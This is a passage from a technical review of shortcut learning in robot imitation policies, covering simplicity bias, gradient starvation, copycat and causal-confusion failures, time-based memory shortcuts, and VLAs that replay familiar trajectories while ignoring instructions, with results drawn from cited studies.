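Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built classification datasets with several cues, each sufficient on its own to predict the class. They defined a cue's complexity as the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. One dataset had a single simple cue, which needed one straight boundary, and 249 complex ones. To find out which cues a trained network used, they scrambled cues in the test data. The network still ranked the classes perfectly when all 249 complex cues were scrambled, but did no better than chance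 when the simple cue was scrambled. Networks were able to learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data once the researchers removed the simple cue.

They found the same with images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

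A more troubling experiment used a simple cue that predicted only 95% of the labels, alongside complex cues that predicted all of them. Six networks still relied on the simple cue. They scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data but between 98.4% and 99.9% on training data, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the rule that explained them. If policies do the same, a developer who sees the training loss fall from 4% to nearly zero cannot assume that the policy has learned to locate the object, because it may still be using the shortcut and have memorised the exceptions.

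All of these were artificial classification problems. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used semi-synthetic data because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is not obvious how to count the straight pieces needed to use a cup's position in a demonstration video.

Later work also disputes how extreme the bias is. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the *activation function*, the nonlinear operation in each unit, and could steer networks towards either half of similar collages. It concludes that gradient descent does not inevitably produce the bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-vehicle pictures and found that networks do generally attend to the vehicle, if the top-ranked components of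 a network are taken as its most important features. This makes it less likely that the original networks had learned nothing about the vehicle, though it does not overturn the finding that their outputs ignored it.

### Gradient starvation

Once one cue predicts the answer, the loss gives little reason to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory for log loss. With two classes, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The influence of that example on the weights is proportional to

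1 / (1 + eᵐ)

This is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. If a shortcut raises m to 5 on every example, each example has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence on anything the network has yet to learn.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network with two interacting features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes and treats the output as a linear function of the weights, an approximation suited to very wide networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) has since proved a related result for a nonlinear two-layer network, again on an artificial problem.

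The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* are harder to interpret. In one, a network classified handwritten digits as low or high, and the digits' colours agreed with the labels in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. A penalty on large output scores raised test accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour predicted more of the training labels than that. Any method that minimised the training loss should have used colour, so the low test score does not by itself show that starvation was the cause. The researchers also used the test conditions to tune the penalty.

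Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is closer to the problem in imitation, because the hair colour that the network had to classify was visible in the picture. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. With ordinary training, accuracy was 94.6% overall and 40.4% on the worst group, blond men. A version of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three points.

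Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about imitation, in which a network learns from a chess book where red arrows mark the best moves. The network can predict every move by following the arrows, and once it does, learning chess would not reduce the loss any further.

Starvation is therefore most relevant where the shortcut is as complete as the arrows, which the mean trajectory is not. If a policy outputs probabilities over narrow bins and receives only the time, it cannot predict the side, so those examples keep influencing the weights. Once it also receives the arm's position, only the first step still trains it to locate the object. Squared error has a similar effect, since the gradient is zero wherever the prediction is exact. Starvation thus explains policies that copy or replay better than it explains policies that average.

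### Longer training, more data and larger networks

One objection is that developers may stop training too early. *Just Ask for Generalization* describes *grokking*, in which a network keeps training after it has completely fit a small synthetic dataset and, much later, starts to generalise quite suddenly. Jang connects this with the finding that very large networks can keep improving on new data after their training loss has reached its minimum, and quotes a colleague, Chelsea Finn, who calls memorization "the first step towards generalization".

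Grokking is a good objection to the claim that a network that has memorised its examples can learn nothing more, but it is a weaker objection when applied to shortcuts. Grokking reduces a high error on held-out examples, whereas a complete shortcut already predicts those examples well, so nobody could tell from the error that anything is missing. The objection is stronger for the mean trajectory, which leaves some loss to remove. The linear model predicts the same pattern, a long plateau followed by a fairly sudden improvement.

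When a simple cue is enough, the available experiments give little reason to expect that longer training will make a network use other features. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on points that it could separate, by a narrow margin, along one axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation all failed to make it use the other axis. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, networks with altered activation functions still came to rely mainly on the simple features after enough iterations, so further training strengthened their preference for the shortcut.

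More data can help if it makes a complex rule more efficient overall than a simple one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), measures efficiency by the number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode every example it fails to predict. A learner should move to the complex rule only when it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the rule's description. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, they found that neural networks followed the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

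In the reaching example, suppose that a rule for locating the object takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule that ignores it. A policy that ignores the object but receives the arm's position needs one additional bit per demonstration, to specify the direction of the first step. Locating the object therefore gives a shorter total description only after 10,000 demonstrations. If the background also revealed the object's side in every recording, and a rule that used it took few bits to describe, locating the object would save no bits, however many similar demonstrations were added. The developer would have to record demonstrations in which the object is not on the side that the background indicates.

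Large networks can also learn both the shortcut and the task rule. The penalised network in the coloured-digit experiment had learned colour as well as shape, but it followed shape when the two conflicted. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that several methods adapt a network to new conditions by retraining only its last layer. This can work only if the earlier layers already contain the useful features. So a network that uses a shortcut may also have learned the task rule. But the robot executes one action, and if the shortcut has more weight when the rules disagree, the arm will still go the wrong way. Researchers can test which rule has more weight by making the cues conflict.

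### An information-theoretic analysis of imitation

The studies of simplicity bias and starvation concern classifiers. Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, addresses robot policies directly, using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The analysis concerns the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a policy's expected loss over all the situations it may meet and its average loss on the n training examples. Let X be the input, Y the action, Z the policy's internal representation of X, φ the part of the network that produces Z, and S the training dataset. Up to constants and smaller terms, the gap is at most of order

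√[(I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S)) / n]

The first term under the root measures how much information the representation keeps about the input beyond what can be inferred from the action. The second measures how much information the encoder φ contains about the particular dataset, and it disappears if a developer freezes a pretrained encoder. Wang recommends compressing the representation and freezing pretrained encoders or adjusting them only lightly, as long as the training loss stays low.

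Wang also argues that robot policies generalise poorly because their data contain too little variety in the actions that follow the same input. More variety would flatten the likelihood surface, which lowers a bound on the information that the weights store about the dataset. It would also help training escape poor solutions.

These results are upper limits on the gap, and lowering a limit need not reduce the gap. Four of the five theorems come from earlier work on neural networks in general. They assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the situations the robot will face, although Wang starts from the premise that real situations extend well beyond the dataset. The argument about variety also assumes that the model has already learned the true distribution of actions and that every possible action keeps some minimum probability. Wang reports no experiments and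 leaves validation to future work.

A policy that has learned a shortcut can also have a small generalisation gap. For example, the mean trajectory has a gap close to zero, although the arm never reaches the object. Wang acknowledges that a small gap does not guarantee good performance and also requires a very low training loss, but in the reaching task the difference between missing the object and finding it is only 4% of the loss. The term for stored information is more relevant to policies that replay individual recordings, because they must store those recordings in their weights.

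Whether collecting more varied actions helps also depends on the policy's output. More variety could make a policy trained with squared error worse, because the policy would average the additional actions, as it does with the two ways of grasping a cup.

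## Copying the last action and counting time steps

Suppose a driver starts or stops braking in 20 of 1,000 recorded frames. A policy that copies the braking state from the previous frame is right 98% of the time, and its 20 errors are the frames where the driver reacted to something. A policy that responds to the road but makes a mistake on a random 3% of frames would score worse on the recordings, even though it is the only one of the two that could drive.

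The previous state is always the driver's in the recordings, but it is the policy's own when the policy runs, so a car that starts with the brake on never moves. Sampling from output probabilities helps little, because the policy learns to repeat the last state with a probability of 0.98. The car then pulls away after 50 frames on average, whatever colour the light is.

This is the *copycat shortcut*, in which the policy predicts the next action from the previous one instead of from the scene. It can do this even without past actions as input, because two successive images usually show how the car or the arm was moving. A higher frame rate makes copying more accurate. At twice the rate, the same drive has 20 changes in 2,000 frames, and copying is right 99% of the time. Predicting a long chunk makes copying less accurate. At the original frame rate, if the changes come at random moments,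 repeating the last state across a 50-frame chunk is right only about 71% of the time. The network can then reduce its error far more by using what the images show of the road, provided the road gives some warning of the change.

### Causal confusion

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the teacher's actions without causing them. Copying the last action is one case. In their hypothetical example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can reach a low loss by braking whenever the light is on, but it then drives badly. The same network drives well if the developer masks the dashboard. The light and the next action are correlated in the recordings because both depend on what the driver did a moment earlier.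 Once the policy is driving, its own actions switch the light on and off, and the correlation no longer helps.

Their experiments trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an input. In two simulated control problems, the previous action was an extra number in the input, and the researchers replaced that number with random noise for the comparison. In three Atari games, it was a symbol printed on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action approached the teacher's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that score. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score.

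The researchers added this cue themselves, so the experiments show that confusion can happen but not how common it is. They cite a more natural case from earlier driving experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove worse in the game, scoring 145 against 269 for distance and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

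To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs. They then ran it with different subsets hidden and kept the choice that scored highest. On the two control problems, a few dozen trial runs closed most of the gap. The method requires a score, a setting where a partly confused policy can be allowed to act, and inputs already separated into meaningful factors, which camera images are not. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a score by varying the system's starting state, but it too tests only small control problems and assumes separated factors.

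### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion without deliberately adding a cue to the input. They trained policies in a driving simulator on recordings of a program that drove with full access to the simulated world. Each policy received a single image, a command such as "take the next right", and the car's speed. It received no history, but the speed reflects pedal use over the previous seconds.

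A car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped in the next frame. The policies learned to associate low speed with no throttle, so they stopped too often and had trouble restarting. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. They counted an attempt as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours, and in most conditions the best overall results came from only 10 hours. All the driving took place in one small town, so the extra hours mostly repeated the same association.

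A policy needs the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so the researchers kept the speed input and also trained the network to predict speed from the image. This encouraged its visual layers to represent things that determine speed, such as traffic lights and free road. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still did not start moving.

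### Copycat agents

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named the copycat problem and proposed two conditions for it. The teacher's successive actions must be strongly correlated, and the policy must be able to recover past actions from its observations. The experiments used six simulated bodies, including a walker and a one-legged hopper. They hid all velocities, so a single frame was not enough to act well, and gave the policies two frames.

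The researchers tested for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six bodies, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the teacher's. For the hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the teacher. Some half-cheetahs never started to move, and a walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the previous action when it should have bent. Predictability alone is weak evidence of copying, since an imitator may move more smoothly than its teacher. The policies with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward, which strengthens the evidence, although six bodies are few for a correlation.

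Their remedy makes the previous action hard to recover from the network's internal features. A second network, the *adversary*, learns to predict the previous action from those features, while the policy's feature layers learn to make it fail. Removing everything about the previous action would do damage, because the next action is usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. It then gains only from what the features reveal about the previous action beyond what the next action already gives away. If eₜ stands for the features, the feature layers maximise

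H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the next action are known. A further penalty limits how much information of any kind the features carry.

The table gives the average reward for each body. Higher is better, and the teacher had access to the velocities.

| Body | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with adversary and penalty | Teacher |
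|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Policies given two frames did better than those given one on five of the six bodies, even though the two-frame policies were copying. History therefore still helped here, unlike in the Grand Theft Auto experiments. Held-out error was misleading on the hopper, where training with the adversary but without the information penalty gave about ten times the error of plain cloning and more than twice the reward. However, Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement when policies worked from images, as most robots now do.

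### Reliance on joint positions

A policy can learn the same shortcut from a robot's joint positions. *Proprioception*, the robot's measurement of its own body, gives the policy the arm's position, and often its motion, more directly than a camera does.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a LessWrong post by an engineering student at the University of Toronto, describes a VLA trained for the BEHAVIOR household challenge. Its loss on held-out data kept falling, but the robot mostly jittered in place. The author concluded that the policy had learned to continue the joints' current motion but not to start one. To make the policy rely on its cameras, the team hid the joint positions in 60% of training examples at first, and less often later.

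The account is plausible, but it doesn't include success rates with and without this change, and the team's final score in the challenge was 1.78%. A robot can also fail to start for a different reason, as Cowling found when he traced his motionless Diffusion Policy to idle frames at the start of the recordings.

### A policy's own actions as evidence

A model that predicts an expert perfectly can still go wrong when it acts on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

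When the model chooses, it has no information about the prize's location, so it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in that box and predicts success with certainty, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. It arises because the prize's location caused the expert's choice but not the model's.

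The repair is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, a term from causal inference for values set from outside the process that normally produces them. An intervention carries no information about its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden fact about the task, a the action, and o what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

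P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way if θ were true. Without this factor, the agent learns from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

A noisier version shows how the error persists. Suppose the expert reaches for the right box nine times in ten. The agent reaches for box 1 at random, and then a clue that is right 60% of the time points to box 2. If the agent counts its own reach as evidence, the odds for box 1 are 9 × 0.4/0.6, or 6 to 1. It therefore gives box 1 a probability of 86% and will probably reach for it again. If it treats the reach as an intervention, it relies only on the clue and gives box 1 a probability of 40%.

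Self-delusion differs from the copycat shortcut because it requires a fact that the expert knew and the policy cannot observe, whereas a copying policy ignores a light that is in its observations. Suppose a robot is trained on people who remembered which drawer held the cup, but it cannot observe where the cup is. After opening a drawer at random, it may behave as though the cup were there. The problem does not arise for a robot told to open the left drawer. When the observation already identifies the task, both formulas give the same answer, and *Shaking the foundations* accepts that self-delusion may not matter much in many practical domains.

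To train a network this way, Ortega and colleagues use what actually happened as the target for observations, and what the expert would have done in the agent's place as the target for actions. Ordinary recordings don't contain the expert's responses to situations the agent created, so a developer would need a teacher to supply them, as in DAgger.

### Diffusion policies and past actions

The copycat experiments used plain regression, but newer policies may fail in the opposite way, by relying too little on past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) adapted the predictability test to three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then divided its error on the demonstrations by its error on the policy's own attempts. A ratio above 1 suggests copying.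 Regression policies scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored between 0.01 and 0.1.

Torne and colleagues infer that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because diffusion policies sample their actions, and this randomness also makes an action harder to predict from the previous one. But their remedy gives the inference some support. They trained the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones, which forces it to retain information about the past actions. At run time, the policy can sample several sequences and execute the one whose reconstructed past best matches the actions it actually took.

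With 16 steps of history, this *past-token prediction* improved results on six simulated tasks by more than 60% on average over the same kind of policy without the additional targets, and by more than 30% over policies without a long history. It preserves information about past actions, while Wen and colleagues' method removes it, because the two methods address opposite faults. Both are meant to produce a policy whose actions depend on its earlier ones about as much as the teacher's did.

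It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from predicting the past. Torne and colleagues trained the image-processing layers on short histories and then froze them, mainly to save memory. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, repeated the method and found that the freezing contributed to its success. They also question whether long histories are as harmful as earlier work suggests. Across nearly 200 policies, the transformer design that Torne and colleagues used did badly with long histories, but a different network design often handled them without any special training.

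In one of their tasks, a robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, withdraws, and then has to push it back to the side it came from. Policies with a long history did better than policies with a short one when trained on the usual number of demonstrations, but worse when trained on half as many, even though only a long history reveals the correct side. When a long-history policy completed both pushes, it usually chose the correct side, so it struggled mainly with pushing the block rather than with remembering where it came from. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

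### Memory that works as a clock

Long histories offer shortcuts besides copying. *BPP* (2026), which describes a method that keeps only a few meaningful past frames, points out that a policy can learn to rely on irrelevant patterns in time even if it never receives its past actions. Elapsed time is one such pattern. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested how it influences VLAs with memory in simulated tasks that require counting.

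In one task, the robot has to pick up a cube and place it on a target a given number of times, from one to five, and then press a button. The scene looks much the same before every repetition, so the robot has to remember how many it has done. The strongest released policy for the benchmark extends π0.5 with a memory of 32 frames, sampled evenly from the whole attempt and labelled with their time steps.

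Zhang and An made the robot hold still twice for five seconds. The pauses changed nothing relevant to the task, but success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 attempts. On another task, carrying a cube back and forth, it fell from 44 to 10. In nearly all the failures, the robot stopped early. In the first task, the robot succeeded with pauses only when it had to do a single repetition, where the first opportunity to press the button is also the right one. When the robot paused in the same way but the researchers kept those frames out of its memory, success returned to within three attempts of the original level, so the pause itself had done no harm.

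The policy had learned to judge its progress partly by time. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions in 89% of cases on the first task and 80% on the second. To test this, the researchers left out the pauses and multiplied the time stamps by 1.5. Success on the first task fell from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. When they halved the stamps, the robot made too many repetitions. Unlike the mean trajectory, which follows time throughout, this policy still used its cameras to find and grasp the cube. Time misled it mainly about when to stop.

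A policy trained without the time stamps still fell to 21 successes on the first task and 14 on the second when the robot paused. Frames from the pauses were taking up space in its memory. In an attempt with 450 working steps, two 100-step pauses make up 200 of the 650 total steps, so they fill about 10 of the 32 frames in memory. Other experiments showed that neither the content of those frames nor the loss of the frames they displaced caused the drop. Zhang and An could not determine which feature of the occupied slots the policy relies on.

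Training on demonstrations with added pauses failed as well. On the first task, pauses stopped lowering success, but only because the policy now counted badly even without them. A better fix was to collapse any stretch in which the world returned to an earlier state into a single frame in memory. Without retraining, this at least doubled success when the robot paused, rolled its wrist back and forth, or grasped at empty air and returned. With empty grasps, success on the carrying task rose from 13 to 43. But the method recovered little of the loss from brief stops at random moments. It also sometimes discards real progress, because a true repetition can return the world to an earlier state. Its detector relies on signals from the simulator that a real robot would have to estimate.

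All these interruptions were scripted and simulated, and most of the analysis concerns one family of policies. On the first task, pauses reduced the successes of one independently developed policy from 50 to 7, but those of another only from 50 to 47.

### Removing cues and keeping memory

The simplest remedy for copying is to remove the history, and many robot policies already run without it. Removing the history does not always remove the cue, since a brake light, a speedometer or a joint angle can show the last action in a single frame. Some tasks also cannot be done reliably without memory. On the cube-counting task, π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts without memory and 47 with the time-sampled memory. But that advantage depended on a steady pace. With two 15-second pauses, the policy without memory succeeded 19 times and the policy with memory 16 times.

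The LessWrong report describes a subtler problem. When its VLA made a new prediction at every step and averaged the recent ones, it could act halfway through a doorway as if the door were still closed, and collide with it. Executing 50 steps before predicting again raised success on navigation tasks from about 30% to 100%. The report suggests that a policy with no record of what it was doing benefits from committing to a plan. The drawback is that the robot then cannot react for about two seconds.

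Hiding an input at random during training is a compromise, and its value depends on what else the input contains. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped in their control problems, but less than searching for the right inputs. When Wen and colleagues hid the earlier frame at random, reward fell below that of plain two-frame cloning on five of the six bodies. That frame was the only source of velocity information. Hiding joint positions should do less harm where the cameras show the arm clearly than where the gripper is out of view.

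Predicting speed or past actions avoids that problem because the policy keeps all its inputs. But neither method prevents copying, and a policy can make these predictions accurately and still choose its next action badly.

Another approach keeps a long memory but controls what enters it. In the conference talk *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) presents a VLA that stores full images for the last few seconds and a written summary of the preceding minutes. The summary does not change when nothing happens, which should protect it from the false progress that Zhang and An observed. In Zhang and An's tests on the cube task, memories organised by completed sub-goals withstood both pauses and idle wrist movements, although robots using them generally counted less accurately when nothing interrupted them. Such a memory is also unsuitable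 for tasks that require waiting for a set time, because the robot then needs a clock.

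## Recognising a familiar scene or instruction and replaying its trajectory

Copying and counting rely on what has already happened in an attempt. A policy can also take a shortcut before the arm moves, by recognising which training task it faces. Suppose a kitchen robot learns ten tasks, each with its own instruction and its own arrangement of objects on the counter. The policy can infer from the arrangement alone which task the demonstrator performed there and repeat the movements, whatever the instruction. It could instead recognise the instruction and make little use of the arrangement.

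A *replay policy* recognises a familiar scene or instruction and replays the trajectory that goes with it. Unlike the mean trajectory, which blends all the tasks and may complete none of them, a replay policy stores a separate trajectory for each task and can complete them all as long as the old movements still work.

### Two conditions for replay

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, contrast replay with a *grounded policy*, which works out what the instruction refers to, finds it in the current scene and acts on the result:

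π(a | o, g) = π(a | w(o, r(g)))

Here o is the observation, g is the instruction, r(g) is the thing it refers to, such as a bowl, and w(o, r(g)) is that thing as it appears in the current scene. If the bowl moves, w changes and so does the action. A replay policy depends only on a *key*, k, which is the training task whose instruction most resembles the current one:

π(a | o, g) = π(a | k(g)), where k(g) = argminⱼ d(f(g), f(gⱼ))

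The function f turns an instruction into a vector, d measures the distance between two vectors, and gⱼ is the instruction for training task j. Comparing scenes instead of instructions gives a policy that uses the scene to choose which trajectory to replay. Both formulas are idealisations.

Replay fits the demonstrations under two conditions. The first is that the key identifies the training task, T. In terms of *conditional entropy*, which measures how much uncertainty about T remains once the key is known, at least one of these must hold:

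H(T | g) ≈ 0 or H(T | o) ≈ 0

LIBERO has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. In every suite except Goal, either the scene layout or the instruction is enough to identify the task. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the scene leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task, and only the instruction identifies it.

The other condition is that the demonstrations of each task follow nearly the same path. Suppose ten tasks send the arm to places spread evenly across a 60 cm table, and within each task the object shifts by up to 1 cm either way. A policy that replays each task's average path accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in the arm's final position and typically misses by 6 mm. Many grippers tolerate that error, so the policy would also pass a test on new instances. If the object could shift by 15 cm either way, replay would leave 20%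 of the variance unexplained and typically miss by almost 9 cm, so learning to locate the object would reduce the training error much more.

### Memorisation in meta-learning

Researchers in *meta-learning* described a similar shortcut before VLAs existed. A meta-learning model receives a few solved examples of a task and should use them to answer new questions about it. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, pointed out that the model can ignore the examples if each question already reveals which task it belongs to. It then needs only one function that answers the questions of every training task. Yin and colleagues call this memorisation, and define its complete form as

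I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where D is the set of examples, x is the question, θ stands for the learned weights and ŷ is the prediction. The equation means that, given the question and the weights, the examples have no influence on the prediction. Such a model is not overfitted in the ordinary sense. It can answer new questions about its training tasks and fails when a new task makes the examples necessary.

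A model cannot use the shortcut if the tasks are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no single function solves them all. In image classification, researchers do this by shuffling the labels, so that a dog may have label 1 in one task and label 4 in the next, and the model can only work out which from the examples. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) expresses the requirement as a higher conditional entropy of the answer given the question. Rotating the pictures does not change that entropy, but shuffling five labels raises it from zero to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Shuffling does not suit every problem, since a system that recommends medicines, for example, cannot learn from prescriptions unrelated to the symptoms.

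Yin and colleagues tested memorisation on a task where shuffling is not an obvious option. The model saw a grey-scale picture of an object on a table and had to predict the object's angle relative to a reference pose. Each object has its own reference pose, so the model needs examples of an unfamiliar object to predict its angle. But with only 50 training objects, a network can memorise all the reference poses. On 15 new objects, a conditional neural process, which summarises the examples in a vector, had a mean squared error of 8.48. MAML, which adjusts its weights to the examples by gradient descent, had an error of 5.39. Models that memorised also had a lower training error than models that used the examples, so selecting models by training error would have favoured memorisation.

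Their remedy limits how much the weights can store about the training tasks. It treats each affected weight as a random variable with a learned mean and variance, and minimises

prediction loss + β · D_KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

The distribution q describes the weights, r is a fixed bell curve, and the divergence D_KL grows as q departs from r. Storing 50 reference poses requires precise weights, so the penalty for it is large. The penalty does not apply to the weights that adapt to the examples, so the network can still use the examples without being penalised for it. The penalty lowered the error of the conditional neural process to 2.89 and that of MAML to 2.26. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network, lowered the error of the conditional neural process only to 6.86. The coefficient β needs tuning, because too high a value prevents the network from storing what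 it needs for any task.

Limiting the information in the network's activations was less reliable than penalising its weights. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network could compute the answer from memory and pass only that answer through the bottleneck, since an angle takes few bits. The gains from the weight penalty varied between problems. It raised MAML's accuracy from 8% to 83% when the model had to classify 20 handwritten characters from one example of each, with labels that stayed fixed across tasks. On photographs from five classes, it raised accuracy from 26% to 44%, only slightly above the 41% of a simple nearest-neighbour method.

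*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) tests a different penalty, which pushes apart the parameters that a model computes for different tasks. When a model memorises, those parameters become nearly identical because the examples no longer change them.

For a robot, the camera image corresponds to the question and the instruction to the examples. If all the tasks share one scene, the image isn't enough to identify the task, so the policy has to use the instruction. But the instruction alone may then be enough to select a memorised trajectory, in which case the policy doesn't have to base its actions on what is in the scene. Preventing both kinds of replay requires tasks in which the right action depends on the image and the instruction together.

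### When the scene identifies the task

Leaving out the instruction is a simple way to test whether a policy can recognise the task from the scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with three VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO. The table gives their success rates.

| Policy | All suites, with instruction | Spatial, without | Object, without | Long, without | Goal, without |
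|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction when the scene identified the task. In the Goal suite, the two stronger policies scored about 10%, which is what a policy would score if it performed the same task every time, since the suite has ten tasks.

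A policy that succeeds without an instruction may still follow one when it receives it, so Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes and asked for a different task that was possible there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. Across four sets of such tasks, π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 31% of attempts and the object from the original task in 66%. It completed the requested task in 13% of attempts and the original one in 61%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the original one in 79%.

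Fang and colleagues describe the conflict between image and instruction with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, g) ∝ P(a | o) · P(g | a, o)

The first factor is the probability of an action given the image alone, and the second measures how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose nearly every demonstration in a scene shows the bowl being picked up, so the image alone makes reaching for the bowl 19 times as likely as reaching for the plate. If an instruction to pick up the plate fits reaching for the plate only 10 times as well as reaching for the bowl, the policy will still reach for the bowl in 66% of attempts. Too strong a preference from the image and too weak a response to the instruction would produce the same failure, so the formula can't be used to determine which is at fault.

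Two further experiments support their account. In the first, removing the original task's object from the scene raised the average success of the three policies from 20% to 40%. Part of that gain may have a simpler cause, because even an arm that reaches for objects at random is right more often when there are fewer of them. In the second, the researchers amplified the effect of the instruction:

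a = aᵥ + ω(aᵥₗ − aᵥ)

The amplified action is aᵥ + ω(aᵥₗ − aᵥ), where aᵥ is the action predicted from the image alone, aᵥₗ is the action predicted from the image and the instruction, and ω multiplies the difference between them. If the image alone gives a target 4 cm to the right and the instruction moves it to 1 cm to the right, then ω = 1.5 moves it to 0.5 cm to the left. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained image-only policy to predict aᵥ, the success rate of π0.5 on requested tasks rose from 13% to 22%. If instructions had mostly directed the arm towards wrong tasks, amplifying their effect should have lowered the success rate.

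### When the instruction identifies the task

Chen and colleagues argue that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 often use the instruction to select a familiar behaviour instead of working out what the current scene requires. They call this *instruction-action binding*. Their argument starts from the training objective of flow matching, the method both policies use to generate actions.

During training, flow matching mixes a recorded action a with random noise z:

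xₛ = (1 − s)z + s·a

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network v receives the mixture, the value of s, the observation and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, a − z. The penalty is squared error, so the best prediction is the conditional mean:

v* = E[a − z | xₛ, s, o, g]

Now suppose that the key k(g) nearly determines the recorded action. Replacing the observation and the instruction with the key then hardly changes this mean:

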